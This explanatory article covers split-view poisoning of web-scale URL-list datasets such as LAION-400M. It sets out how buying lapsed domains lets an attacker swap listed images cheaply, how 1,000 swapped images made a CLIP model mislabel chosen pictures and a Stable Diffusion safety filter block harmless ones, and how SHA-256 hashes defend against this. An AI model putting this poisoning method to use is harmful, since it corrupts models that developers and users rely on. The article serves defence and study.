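# Hashing and snapshot pinning of web-scale training data against split-view poisoning

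## How training data is published, and what a hash can prove

Large image and language models learn from billions of examples scraped from the web. Many of their training datasets are lists of web addresses and don't include the images or pages themselves, so anyone training on one has to download whatever each address returns that day. Web content changes, so the person training may get something different from what the person who compiled the list saw. In split-view poisoning, an attacker causes that difference deliberately.

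Two measures defend against split-view poisoning. Whoever compiles the list can publish a cryptographic hash of every item, a short fingerprint that exposes any later substitution. They can instead publish a fixed copy of the content, and users can pin their training to it, meaning that they train only on that exact version. Both measures protect content only against changes made after someone records it.

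### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing content in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall performance. A targeted attack makes the model get particular inputs wrong while it handles the rest as before. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and behaves normally without it.

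The attacker needs very little material. Neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, but they handle deliberate errors badly. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite earlier experiments in which altering 0.001% of an uncurated dataset was enough for certain targeted and backdoor attacks. In a dataset of 5.8 billion images, that is 58,000. They also note that hundreds of papers on poisoning assume the attacker can already edit the training set. How an outsider would get material into a dataset of that size depends on how the dataset is distributed to its users.

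### Lists of addresses and copies of content

A dataset's maintainer is the person or group that compiles and publishes it, and a client is anyone who downloads it to train a model. A maintainer can publish web data in two forms.

A URL-list dataset is a set of N pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is the address of the i-th item and c_i is its accompanying text, usually a caption or a label. Carlini and colleagues call this a "distributed dataset". The client gets the captions from the maintainer and the content from thousands or millions of websites that the maintainer does not run.

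A snapshot is a set of N items x_i that the maintainer has copied from their addresses and distributes directly. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, and Common Crawl, a public repository, publishes snapshots of crawled web pages. Because pages change, maintainers make new snapshots periodically, often every month.

LAION-5B is a web-scale example of the list form. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released it in March 2022 as an open resource for training models on images and text together. The datasheet in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont, Vencu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. The team extracted image addresses from Common Crawl, along with the alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. They then filtered the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. English pairs had to score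 above 0.28, and pairs in other languages needed 0.26. This left 5.8 billion pairs from more than 50 billion available images. Each entry also holds the picture's width and height, its CLIP score, and estimates of how likely it is to carry a watermark or to be unsuitable for work.

The maintainer's software once examined every picture, and the scores in the list describe the pictures it examined. LAION did not keep those pictures. A client who uses the list today has to download each picture again, and nothing in the entry shows whether the download is the picture that was scored.

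The plainest reason to publish addresses instead of content is storage. Carlini and colleagues put the images behind LAION-5B at several hundred terabytes, and according to the datasheet, that is too large to archive. Downloading the images is much easier than hosting them. With img2dataset, an open-source download tool, ten machines can collect the whole dataset in about a week. Copyright is another reason. LAION licenses its own metadata freely but does not own the images or the texts, and a maintainer who distributes copies of other people's pictures takes on legal risk that a maintainer who distributes only addresses may avoid.

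Publishing the addresses of images instead of copies helps protect privacy, but it also allows images to be replaced. Someone who finds a private photograph of themselves through LAION's search tool can ask the website that hosts it to take it down. Once the website does so, later clients can't download the photograph from that address, so it has in effect left the dataset without any action by LAION. (Clients who downloaded it earlier still have it.) But the website's owner can also replace the picture, and so can whoever owns the site next, for example after the domain has expired. A maintainer who switches to fixed copies prevents both withdrawal and replacement, so the safer arrangement makes it harder for people to have their photographs removed.

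The list itself stays fixed. LAION wrote in the datasheet that it would not update LAION-5B, except to remove specific samples on request. Carlini and colleagues compare the situation to the distinction in C between a pointer to a constant value and a constant pointer to a value that may change. Practitioners treat a list of addresses as the first kind, but they have downloaded the second, because the content at a fixed address can change.

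### One image on a timeline

A single image is enough to set out the attacks. Suppose that a photograph of a lighthouse sits at some address, with the caption "lighthouse at dusk". Three moments matter:

- The capture time, t_i, is when the maintainer records the photograph, either by copying it or by taking its hash. Say noon on 1 November 2021.
- The download time, t_i′, is when a client fetches it. Say 1 June 2023. Every client has a different one.
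- The time of the attack, t̂_i, is when the attacker puts an altered picture at the address.

The detection time, Δ, is how long malicious content stays up before moderators remove it. It may be minutes on a closely watched site, but it has no limit on an abandoned one because nobody is checking.

The order of these moments decides what kind of attack it is.

| Attacker's change | What the maintainer captures | What the client trains on | Name |
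|---|---|---|---|
| Between t_i and t_i′ | The lighthouse | The altered picture, fetched from the address | Split-view poisoning |
| Shortly before t_i, by less than Δ | The altered picture | The altered picture, from the snapshot | Frontrunning poisoning |
| Long before t_i, unnoticed | The altered picture | The altered picture, from list or snapshot | Long-term planting |
| After t_i′ | The lighthouse | The lighthouse | No effect on this client |

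In split-view poisoning, the attacker does not know when clients will download the data, and so must keep control of the domain until they do. Someone who buys the domain in 2022 and keeps it will reach the client that downloads in June 2023 and every later client.

Frontrunning suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Suppose the lighthouse appears on a site that anyone may edit, and the moderators need two hours to spot vandalism. An edit made at 11.30 is still there at noon, when the maintainer's software copies the page. The moderators restore the page at 13.30, but the copy doesn't change. The attack therefore works against permanent snapshots, of which Wikipedia's are the standard example. It would achieve little against an ordinary list of addresses, because the client of 2023 would visit the live page and find the lighthouse restored.

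In long-term planting, the attacker publishes a page or picture years ahead, so there is no race. Nobody has a reason to object to it, and the maintainer collects it along with everything else.

Items in one dataset can have capture times months apart. LAION, for example, filtered its data from September 2021 to January 2022. A maintainer may also add hashes to a list that is already a year old. If the original files are gone and the maintainer has to fetch them again, the capture time is the date of the new fetch, and the maintainer will record anything an attacker changed during that year as original.

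### What a cryptographic hash is

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of almost any length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the functions in common use. SHA-256, from NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits (about two million terabytes) and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same output, and any change to the input almost certainly gives a different one. A reader cannot tell from two values alone that their inputs were nearly the same. For example, the SHA-256 value of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

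A hash is also small, at 32 bytes, so hashes for the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 186 gigabytes. The dataset's list of addresses and captions already takes up some 800 gigabytes, so adding the hashes would make it about a quarter larger. The images take up hundreds of times more space than either the list or the hashes.

Plenty of functions shorten their input without being of any use for security. Take one that adds up the digits of a number and keeps the last digit of the sum. The number 2741 has digits that add up to 14, so its value is 4. Breaking this function takes no effort, and the three ways of breaking it correspond to the three properties that NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page on the approved algorithms, lists as requirements:

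- Preimage resistance: given only a hash value, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. The toy function fails, because anyone who sees the value 4 can offer 13.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same value. Given 2741, it is enough to shuffle the digits and answer 1274.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a value, even with a free choice of both. Here 19 and 28 will do, since both give 0.

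The word "feasibly" is necessary in these definitions because collisions must exist for any function with more possible inputs than outputs. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit values. There are 2^256 messages of 256 bits but only 2^160 possible hash values, so an enormous number of message pairs must have the same value. Calling a hash function secure is therefore a claim about what people can find with the methods and machines they have.

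*Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) shows that the usual informal descriptions of hash security cover several different claims. It separates seven, according to whether the function and the target are random or fixed in advance. The textbook claim that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance holds for two of the paper's formal versions of second-preimage resistance and fails for the third. These distinctions don't give an attacker a way to break SHA-256, but they are a reason to ask which property a given use of hashing relies on.

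NIST expresses the strength of each property in bits, where n bits means that the best known general attack needs around 2^n steps. SHA-256 has a strength of 256 bits against preimage attacks and 128 bits against collision attacks. Its strength against second-preimage attacks is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file, so a one-mebibyte image, which has 2^14 blocks, gets 242 bits. A machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need more than 10^47 years to try 2^242 files, and about ten trillion years to find a collision.

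### What a matching hash proves

A hash function provides a simple defence against split-view poisoning. At capture time, the maintainer computes h_i = H(x_i) from the content x_i at url_i and publishes the triple (url_i, c_i, h_i). The client later fetches content x_i′ from the same address and keeps the item only if H(x_i′) = h_i.

To pass this check, the attacker who buys the lighthouse's domain in 2022 needs a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original photograph. Finding one is a second-preimage problem, or a preimage problem if only the photograph's hash survives. Collision resistance matters when the attacker can act before the maintainer records the hash. The attacker could then prepare an innocent file and a poisoned file with the same hash, let the maintainer record the innocent one, and swap them afterwards. Every client's check would still succeed. This is a reason to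 insist on SHA-256 even when an older function such as MD5 would be quicker. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, partly because of a published attack, and rates its collision resistance at under 80 bits.

A successful check proves, for practical purposes, that the client holds the same bytes that the maintainer recorded at t_i. This proof does not require trust in the website, its present owner or any previous owner of the domain. However, an image that was already poisoned when it was captured will still pass the check, and a match does not show that the caption is accurate. A failed check shows only that the bytes differ, which could be the result of an attack or could mean that the website compressed its images to save space.

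The hash check protects against changes made between t_i and t_i′, but not against changes made before t_i. A snapshot gives the same protection because its client never goes back to the original address.

### Who has to be honest

Any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the people and software involved. Carlini and colleagues state their assumptions, most of which restrict the attacker. Their attacker has modest skill and little money, can read the published list, and can alter the content at a small number of its addresses. The attacker cannot add or remove addresses or change the captions. An attacker who wants a model to mislabel lighthouses therefore has to find addresses whose captions already mention lighthouses and change only the pictures.

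Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone except the attacker behaves honestly. The maintainer sends the same list to every client, no insider or intruder has tampered with it, and the download software visits each address and computes each hash. An honest maintainer can still record a poisoned page without knowing it. The study leaves out some other routes, such as breaking into a website or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the client, which Carlini and colleagues say would only make the attacker's job easier. A hash check would catch both if they happened after the capture.

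Hash checking would not catch a dishonest or compromised maintainer, who could rewrite the hashes along with the rest of the list. Such a maintainer could also send a poisoned version to a chosen few clients and a different version to everyone else. For the same reason, the hashes have to reach the client by a path that the attacker does not control. A hash stored on the same server as the picture would be worthless, because a new owner of the server could replace both. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the list's entries, including the hashes, in public logs modelled on certificate transparency, a system of open registers where anyone can inspect the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Clients could then confirm that they had all received the same list. Carlini and colleagues defend the simpler assumption that maintainers and download tools can be trusted, because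 clients already trust them and a defence built on that trust is the quickest to put into practice.

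## How split-view poisoning works, and what it cost in 2022 and 2023

Publishing hashes protects clients only if their software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two early datasets of celebrity faces, both listed a cryptographic hash for every photograph. Neither came with an official download tool, so clients used scripts that other people had posted on GitHub. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate verification script. PubFig's first release also lacked hashes, which its maintainers added in version 1.2.

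Carlini and colleagues studied ten URL-list datasets in all. The other eight were larger and came later, and in 2022 none of them gave clients a cryptographic hash of the images' content. They were VGG Face, another collection of celebrity faces, and seven datasets that pair pictures with captions from web pages: Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and COYO-700M.

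Two of the releases included hashes that a client might have mistaken for secure checks of the image contents. LAION published a "joined" version of LAION-5B with a hash in every row, but it computed that hash from the URL and caption text, so the hash stays the same if someone replaces the image. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same perceptual hash.

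### What happens when a domain lapses

Carlini and colleagues chose the simplest way to gain control of a listed address, which is to buy its domain name after the owner lets it expire. The Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the server behind a name, grants names on short leases that the holder must keep renewing for a fee. When the holder stops paying, the lease lapses and anyone can register the name.

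Suppose the lighthouse photograph was on the website of a small sailing club that closed in 2022 and stopped paying for its domain. The photograph's address stays in the dataset's list. For a while, the DNS lookup fails because the domain does not exist, and clients' download tools skip the photograph. Then an attacker buys the domain and sets up a server that returns a picture of the attacker's choice to anyone who requests that exact address. The next client's tool receives an ordinary image file and stores it with the caption "lighthouse at dusk". The attacker does not need to break into anything or know who the client is.

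Encrypted connections don't prevent split-view poisoning. When a browser or download tool connects over HTTPS, it checks for a certificate showing that the server belongs to whoever controls the domain, which is the attacker once the attacker has bought it. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, for every domain they bought, so they could answer encrypted requests as well as unencrypted ones.

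Criminals were buying lapsed domains long before anyone applied the idea to training data. They have taken over the domains of defunct banks, and domains from which other websites were still loading JavaScript. People and programs go on trusting a domain name after its owner has changed, which security researchers call "residual trust". Miramirkhani and colleagues argued in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022) that some domains are valuable to an attacker but of little interest to the businesses that compete to register expired names. An attacker can buy such a domain without entering an auction. A closed sailing club's domain could easily be one of them, since the pictures it used to host add nothing to its resale value. The practice continues, and *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting malicious re-registered domains in companies'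 network traffic.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

To find out how many images an attacker could reach in this way, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in the ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres in different parts of the world. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the DNS response for a name that doesn't exist. They would not have counted a domain just because its server was briefly offline.

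An expired domain is not always for sale. Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as buyable if it had expired and at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They excluded names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

Carlini and colleagues then estimated how many images in each dataset an attacker could control with a given budget. Using Google Domains prices from August 2022, they divided the number of images on each domain by the domain's price and ranked the domains by the result. An attacker with a fixed budget would buy from the top of this ranking down. They collected prices only for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so their estimates are minimums.

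For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, the shares correspond to these numbers of pictures:

| What the attacker can pay | Share of LAION-400M | Images, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| $60 a year | at least 0.01% | 41,000 |
| $1,000 | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| No limit, if every expired domain were for sale | 0.71% | 2.9 million |

At the lowest budget, an image costs about 0.15 cents. At $1,000 the average is closer to half a cent, because the attacker has already bought the domains that offer the most images for the money. The $60 is an annual price, so an attacker who wants to reach clients three years later has to keep renewing the domains.

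The same $60 was enough to buy control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. Carlini and colleagues chose that percentage as a benchmark because an earlier study by Carlini and Terzis had shown that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset could be enough to attack a model trained on pictures and captions together. The attacker in that study could also write the captions, whereas someone who buys a domain controls only the pictures, so it was not yet clear that 0.01% would be enough.

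Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. In PubFig, the oldest of the ten, the share was 6.48%, about nine times that of LAION-400M. This suggests that a list of addresses becomes more vulnerable to poisoning every year unless its maintainer removes the dead ones, and most maintainers never changed their lists after publication.

Most people download a dataset soon after its release, when few of its domains have had time to lapse, but some may already have expired. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were conducting their study, and they checked its domains the same day. They found that 0.15% of the images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $10,000 in total. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the data, and some of the domains they visited early on had lapsed before they published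 the list. Even the first client to download COYO-700M could therefore have received an attacker's pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also bought some domains. Their slides for a 2023 talk contain the sentence "I now own 0.01% of LAION", followed by a list that also includes COYO-700M, both Conceptual Captions datasets and the three face datasets. The slides include a sketch of the server's program, which could have returned a poisoned picture to anyone who requested an image. It returned the standard "404 Not Found" error instead, so download tools skipped those images, as they would have if nobody had bought the domains.

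### Who was still downloading

A poisoned address does no harm if nobody downloads from it again. Some of these datasets were already several years old, and a research group that wanted one might have copied the files from another group. To find out whether people were still downloading from the original addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three buyable ones that had hosted the most images and three picked at random. They recorded every request to these domains for six months from August 2022. For each request, they stored the time, the web address requested and a hash of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet.

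About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six every second. Many came from search engines, other automated crawlers and ordinary visitors, so Carlini and colleagues needed a way to recognise someone downloading a whole dataset. They counted an IP address as a download of dataset D if it met two conditions within some period:

- Recall: it requested at least 90% of the images that D listed on the six domains, including at least one image from each domain.
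- Precision: at least 50% of its requests to the purchased domains were for images that D listed.

A search engine's crawler will usually fail the precision rule, because it requests many pages that have nothing to do with the dataset. A person who follows an old link to one picture will fail the recall rule. For CC-3M, the domains received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 IP addresses. Of these addresses, 2,007 passed the precision rule, 70 passed the recall rule, and 64 passed both. Those 64 made 28,000 of the monthly requests, more than half.

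The order of the requests supports this interpretation. The images in these lists are in random order, and most of the IP addresses that Carlini and colleagues identified requested them in exactly that order, from first to last, which is hard to explain unless they were working through the list. Some clients finished within hours and others took weeks. About three quarters of the traffic also carried the browser label built into img2dataset, which names an outdated version of Firefox.

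Over the six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Even the least popular dataset had at least three a month. According to the slides, LAION-400M had more than 10, CC-3M more than 29 and Conceptual 12M more than 33. An attacker therefore has to choose between an older dataset, where more of the images are on domains that are for sale, and a newer one, which more people download.

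The true number of downloads may well be higher, because the method assumes that each client uses a single IP address. The ten machines that can collect LAION-5B in a week might each use a different address, in which case none would request 90% of the images and the method would miss the download. Large organisations are the most likely to work this way. Carlini and colleagues also found that few people downloaded the billion-image lists in full. Many wanted a smaller selection such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from the English part of LAION-5B. These clients request too few of the listed images to meet the recall rule, but they would still receive poisoned images from any purchased domain in their selection.

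### The search for earlier attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains before Carlini and colleagues did, so they looked for signs that someone had. A domain used in such an attack should have changed owner since the dataset's release and should now host different images. Public registration records show when someone last bought a domain. Detecting changed images requires the originals or some record of them.

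Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC-3M and examined every domain that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images. When they compared the images by visual similarity, only one domain showed both traces. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing cryptographic hashes flagged two more domains, but both were false alarms because the original owners had let their registrations lapse, then renewed them, and had re-encoded their images.

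LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images. Carlini and colleagues had only the CLIP embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each image, from the release in November 2021. They compared these with embeddings of the images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed measurably, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. These were too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still had their original owners or were up for sale, and none looked malicious.

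This is good evidence that nobody had carried out a large, careless attack, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A few thousand domains are about a thousandth of the 4.2 million, and if an attacker had changed 1,000 pictures across several dozen domains, those domains would probably not have been among the 700 with the most changes. A server can also return the original picture to some visitors and an altered one to others, which a single test download might not reveal.

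MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, later added an entry for the split-view attack. The copy of that entry in PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* lists it as an exercise by researchers.

### What a thousand replaced pictures can do

Carlini and colleagues still had to show that controlling the images alone was enough to change a model's behaviour, and to show it on a much larger dataset. Carlini and Terzis had trained on 3 million images, and LAION-400M has more than a hundred times as many.

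The new experiment used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Such a model has two parts: f, which turns a picture into an embedding, and g, which does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the embedding of each picture closer to that of its caption. The trained model can then classify a picture I without any further training, by choosing the label c whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's:

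predicted label = the c that maximises cos(f(I), g(c))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The labels came from ImageNet, a standard image dataset with 1,000 categories.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of something else as an apple. The attacker finds 1,000 images that are hosted on buyable domains and have the word "apple" in their captions, and replaces them all with that photograph. During training, the model repeatedly sees the photograph beside captions about apples, and f(I) moves towards g("apple"). Carlini and colleagues did this for ten labels, with a different 1,000 images for each.

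For their second set of targets, Carlini and colleagues tried to make the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, block harmless pictures. The filter compares a picture's embedding with the embeddings of a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable ("not safe for work", or NSFW) concepts and blocks the picture if any similarity is above a threshold. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and used each one to replace 1,000 images that LAION-400M's metadata marked as unsafe. LAION had published these labels to help clients avoid unsuitable images, but an attacker can also use them to choose captions.

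They replaced the pictures only in their own copy of the dataset, so no other client received a poisoned picture. Because training takes a lot of computation, they tested all twenty targets in a single model, trained for 32 passes through the data on 16 GPUs. The model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures in the first group, and the attack succeeded for about nine of ten in the second.

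Each target required 1,000 of the dataset's 408 million images, or 0.00025%, which is one-fortieth of the 0.01% benchmark. (The paper's appendix misprints 0.00025% as 0.000025%.) The attacker did not write any captions. All twenty targets together required at most 0.005% of the dataset.

The domains for the ten ImageNet labels cost no more than $1,000 in total, an average of at most $100 per label, and those for the ten filter targets also cost less than $1,000. At the cheapest rate, 1,000 images of any subject would have cost about $1.50. The attacker pays more because the captions have to be about the right subject. If few captions mention that subject, the attacker might not find 1,000 images on domains that are for sale.

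The experiment shows that the attack can work, but the success rates are imprecise. With six successes in ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, and all the trials shared one training run. The attack also makes the model misclassify only the pictures the attacker selects in advance, not others of the same kind.

A careful client might also have removed much of this poison unintentionally. The attack on each target used 1,000 copies of the same photograph, and many training pipelines delete duplicate images. Repeating LAION's CLIP filtering after the download would probably remove a photograph unrelated to its caption. Carlini and colleagues don't describe either step in their experiment. An attacker who expected such checks could vary the copies or alter them to score well with CLIP, but this would take some extra effort and might lower the success rate.

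### How novel the attack was, and what has happened since

Carlini and colleagues published their results as a preprint in 2023 and presented them in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The reviewers accepted the paper but questioned how much of it was new, because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing and so reveals no flaw in any established security mechanism. Carlini and colleagues agreed with that premise but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the protection, and that maintainers had released three more datasets without hashes after the preprint appeared. They compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A complete defence against SQL injection also exists, but attacks continue because many programmers don't use it.

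The reviewers are right that hashing solves the technical problem, but PubFig and FaceScrub support the reply. The maintainers of both datasets had published hashes, and most of the download scripts ignored them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the domain measurement in 2025 or 2026. The closest equivalent is an informal check from 25 October 2023, in OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*. It counted 112,843 domains in Conceptual Captions and estimated that thousands had expired, but it did not repeat the lookups as Carlini and colleagues had. More recent work has examined other ways outsiders can get material into training data. For example, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines public comments.

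Recent studies measure how many listed addresses have stopped working. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a crawl of DataComp, a newer dataset of image URLs and captions. Of the roughly 372 million addresses the crawler had processed, 76.1% passed the download stage and about 89 million did not. Text datasets have the same problem. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages and documents that users must download again from the original addresses. In a test on 3 August 2026, its creators could still download only 36% of sampled web pages and 40% of sampled PDF files.

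These figures on failed downloads can't replace a count of domains that an attacker could buy, because a download can fail while the domain still belongs to its original owner. Someone may have deleted the page, or the server may turn automated tools away. A university that takes down an old lecture, for example, keeps its domain, so an attacker can't use the dead link.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 DataComp images that no longer downloaded with 1,000 that did. The missing images had been slightly larger on average, with slightly more faces and slightly higher CLIP scores. So the dead addresses in such a list are not mainly its poorest entries, and an attacker who bought some of their domains would acquire captions that had matched their original images well.

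Governments now treat the risk as established. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which recommends ways to protect the data behind AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists expired domains among the risks in the data supply chain. BABL AI's summary, *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, repeats the $60 figure for poisoning a web-scale dataset. That price dates from August 2022, and some dataset maintainers have since begun publishing hashes.

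## Adding hashes to URL lists, from 2023

Carlini and colleagues disclosed the split-view attack to the maintainers of the datasets they had studied and asked them to add a SHA-256 hash of every image to their URL lists. They considered a fixed copy of the images the simplest defence, but unrealistic because of storage, privacy and copyright. Most of the download scripts for PubFig and FaceScrub had ignored the available hashes, so Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool used for most of the downloads they had observed.

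### The check, step by step

Suppose the earlier lighthouse photograph is a 130,000-byte JPEG, a typical size for a web image. The maintainer does the first two steps, and the client's download tool does the rest.

1. At the capture time, noon on 1 November 2021, the maintainer's software downloads the file and computes the SHA-256 hash of the bytes exactly as they arrived. Say the value begins 7c41e09a.
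2. The maintainer publishes the triple (url_i, c_i, h_i), which here is the photograph's address, the caption "lighthouse at dusk" and the hash.
3. On 1 June 2023, the client's tool requests the address and receives a file, x_i′.
4. The tool hashes x_i′ straight away, before it resizes the picture or alters it in any other way.
5. If all 64 hexadecimal digits agree with the published hash, the tool keeps the picture. If any digit differs, it drops the picture and the caption together.
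6. The tool then resizes the picture and saves it for training.

The tool keeps the photograph if the sailing club still hosts the original file. If an attacker has bought the domain and put up a different picture, the hash doesn't match and the tool drops the picture. The tool also drops the genuine photograph if the club's hosting company has recompressed it.

The client has to hash each picture before resizing it, because resizing changes the file's bytes. By default, img2dataset scales each picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels, fills the remaining space with white borders and saves the result as a new JPEG. The hash of that JPEG won't match the maintainer's, even when the picture is genuine. A client who keeps only the resized pictures therefore can't check them later.

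The maintainer and the client must also hash exactly the same text. Bharti (2026) ran into this problem in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, a study of a public registry of tools for AI agents. The software that stored the hashes had stripped surplus spaces from each description before hashing it, so recomputing the hashes from the unstripped text wrongly marked 34 of 781 descriptions as out of date.

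This mistake is unlikely with image files, since the downloaded file is the obvious thing to hash. It is easier to make with web pages, because a maintainer could hash a page's HTML code or the text extracted from it, and two extraction programs may produce slightly different text from the same page.

### What the hashes cost

Re-LAION-5B, LAION's August 2024 revision of LAION-5B, lists 5,526,641,167 pairs. The space its hashes take up depends on the hash function and on how the maintainer stores the values.

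| Hash function | Bytes per image | Total for Re-LAION-5B | Total as hexadecimal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 16 | 88 GB | 177 GB |
| SHA-1 | 20 | 111 GB | 221 GB |
| SHA-256 | 32 | 177 GB | 354 GB |

Hexadecimal text takes twice the space of raw bytes because it uses two characters for every byte, although compressing the files recovers much of the difference. Public lists still use the text form. For example, a user named Hennara uploaded a list of 117.6 million image addresses, with rewritten captions and a SHA-256 column, to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. At 64 characters each, the hashes account for about 7.5 of the list's 68 gigabytes before compression.

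According to the *img2dataset* documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a download of all 5.8 billion LAION-5B images came to 240 terabytes. The SHA-256 hashes would add less than 0.1% to that. Hashing a file of 130,000 bytes typically takes a processor well under a millisecond, compared with several milliseconds to resize one image.

Hashing each image while collecting it adds almost no work for the maintainer. Adding hashes to an existing list takes more work if nobody kept the files, because the maintainer has to download every image again.

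### The check in img2dataset is optional

img2dataset gained the check in version 1.41.0. GitHub's *HISTORY.md*, a copy of the tool's changelog, credits it to Nicholas Carlini and Georgios Smyrnis. Two options control it.

The first, compute_hash, sets which hash the tool computes from each raw image and stores with its metadata. The choices are MD5, SHA-256 (the default, according to PyPI), SHA-512 and none. The other option, verify_hash, takes the name of the column containing the maintainer's hashes and the type of hash used. Its default is None, so the tool doesn't compare hashes unless the user sets it.

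A client who leaves both options at their defaults gets a SHA-256 value for every image. That value alone doesn't protect against a swapped image, because the tool computes it from whatever the server returned, even an attacker's picture. It is useful only when someone compares it with the maintainer's value.

If the maintainer published SHA-256 hashes, the client can compare them with the stored values after the download and delete every image whose values differ. If the maintainer published only MD5 hashes, the client has no stored values to compare them with. If the images have also been resized, the only remedy is to download them again with the right settings.

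The default matters because about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues recorded came from img2dataset. The new option protects only users who switch it on and whose list contains hashes, although Carlini and colleagues write that it prevents their attack for anyone using the tool. If one user in ten switched it on, the check would cover less than 8% of the requests. The documentation on PyPI describes the check as an option for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

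A practical reason for leaving the check off is that many lists have no hashes, and maintainers can give the hash column any name. The tool could still look for a column with a conventional name, such as "sha256", and warn the user if there isn't one. The project has adopted a more cautious default before. Since version 1.39.0, img2dataset has skipped images whose websites send a "noai" signal, unless the user overrides this.

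Maintainers can also address the problem by publishing a download command that includes the check. Without one, people downloading the data have to work out what the hashes are for. In *hash in the metadata*, a July 2023 discussion on the Hugging Face page for LAION's high-resolution subset, qqlu1992 (2023) asked how to check the hash in the files, and the discussion shows no reply. The question may have been about LAION's older hash of the URL and caption.

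### Which datasets have hashes

Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets in their study began releasing SHA-256 hashes of the images: both Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION, which maintains LAION-5B, instead describes MD5 and SHA-1 hashes in its announcement of Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), and says it computed them in March 2023 in response to the study.

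CommonPool is the clearest case of a new dataset that adopted the recommendation. It contains 12.8 billion image URLs with captions and is the basis of DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers compete to select the best training data. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released a SHA-256 hash for each image and cited the poisoning study as their reason.

| Dataset | Hashes of the image files | Source |
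|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes, published before the study | Carlini and colleagues |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | SHA-256, added after the study | Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | SHA-256 in one account, MD5 and SHA-1 in the other | Carlini and colleagues; LAION |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only | Carlini and colleagues |
| VGG Face | None reported | Carlini and colleagues |
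| CommonPool (2023) | SHA-256 from the start | Gadre and colleagues |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC (2023) | None | Carlini and colleagues |

The three datasets in the last row, which came out after the preprint, together list about a billion items. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of each dataset was already on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each.

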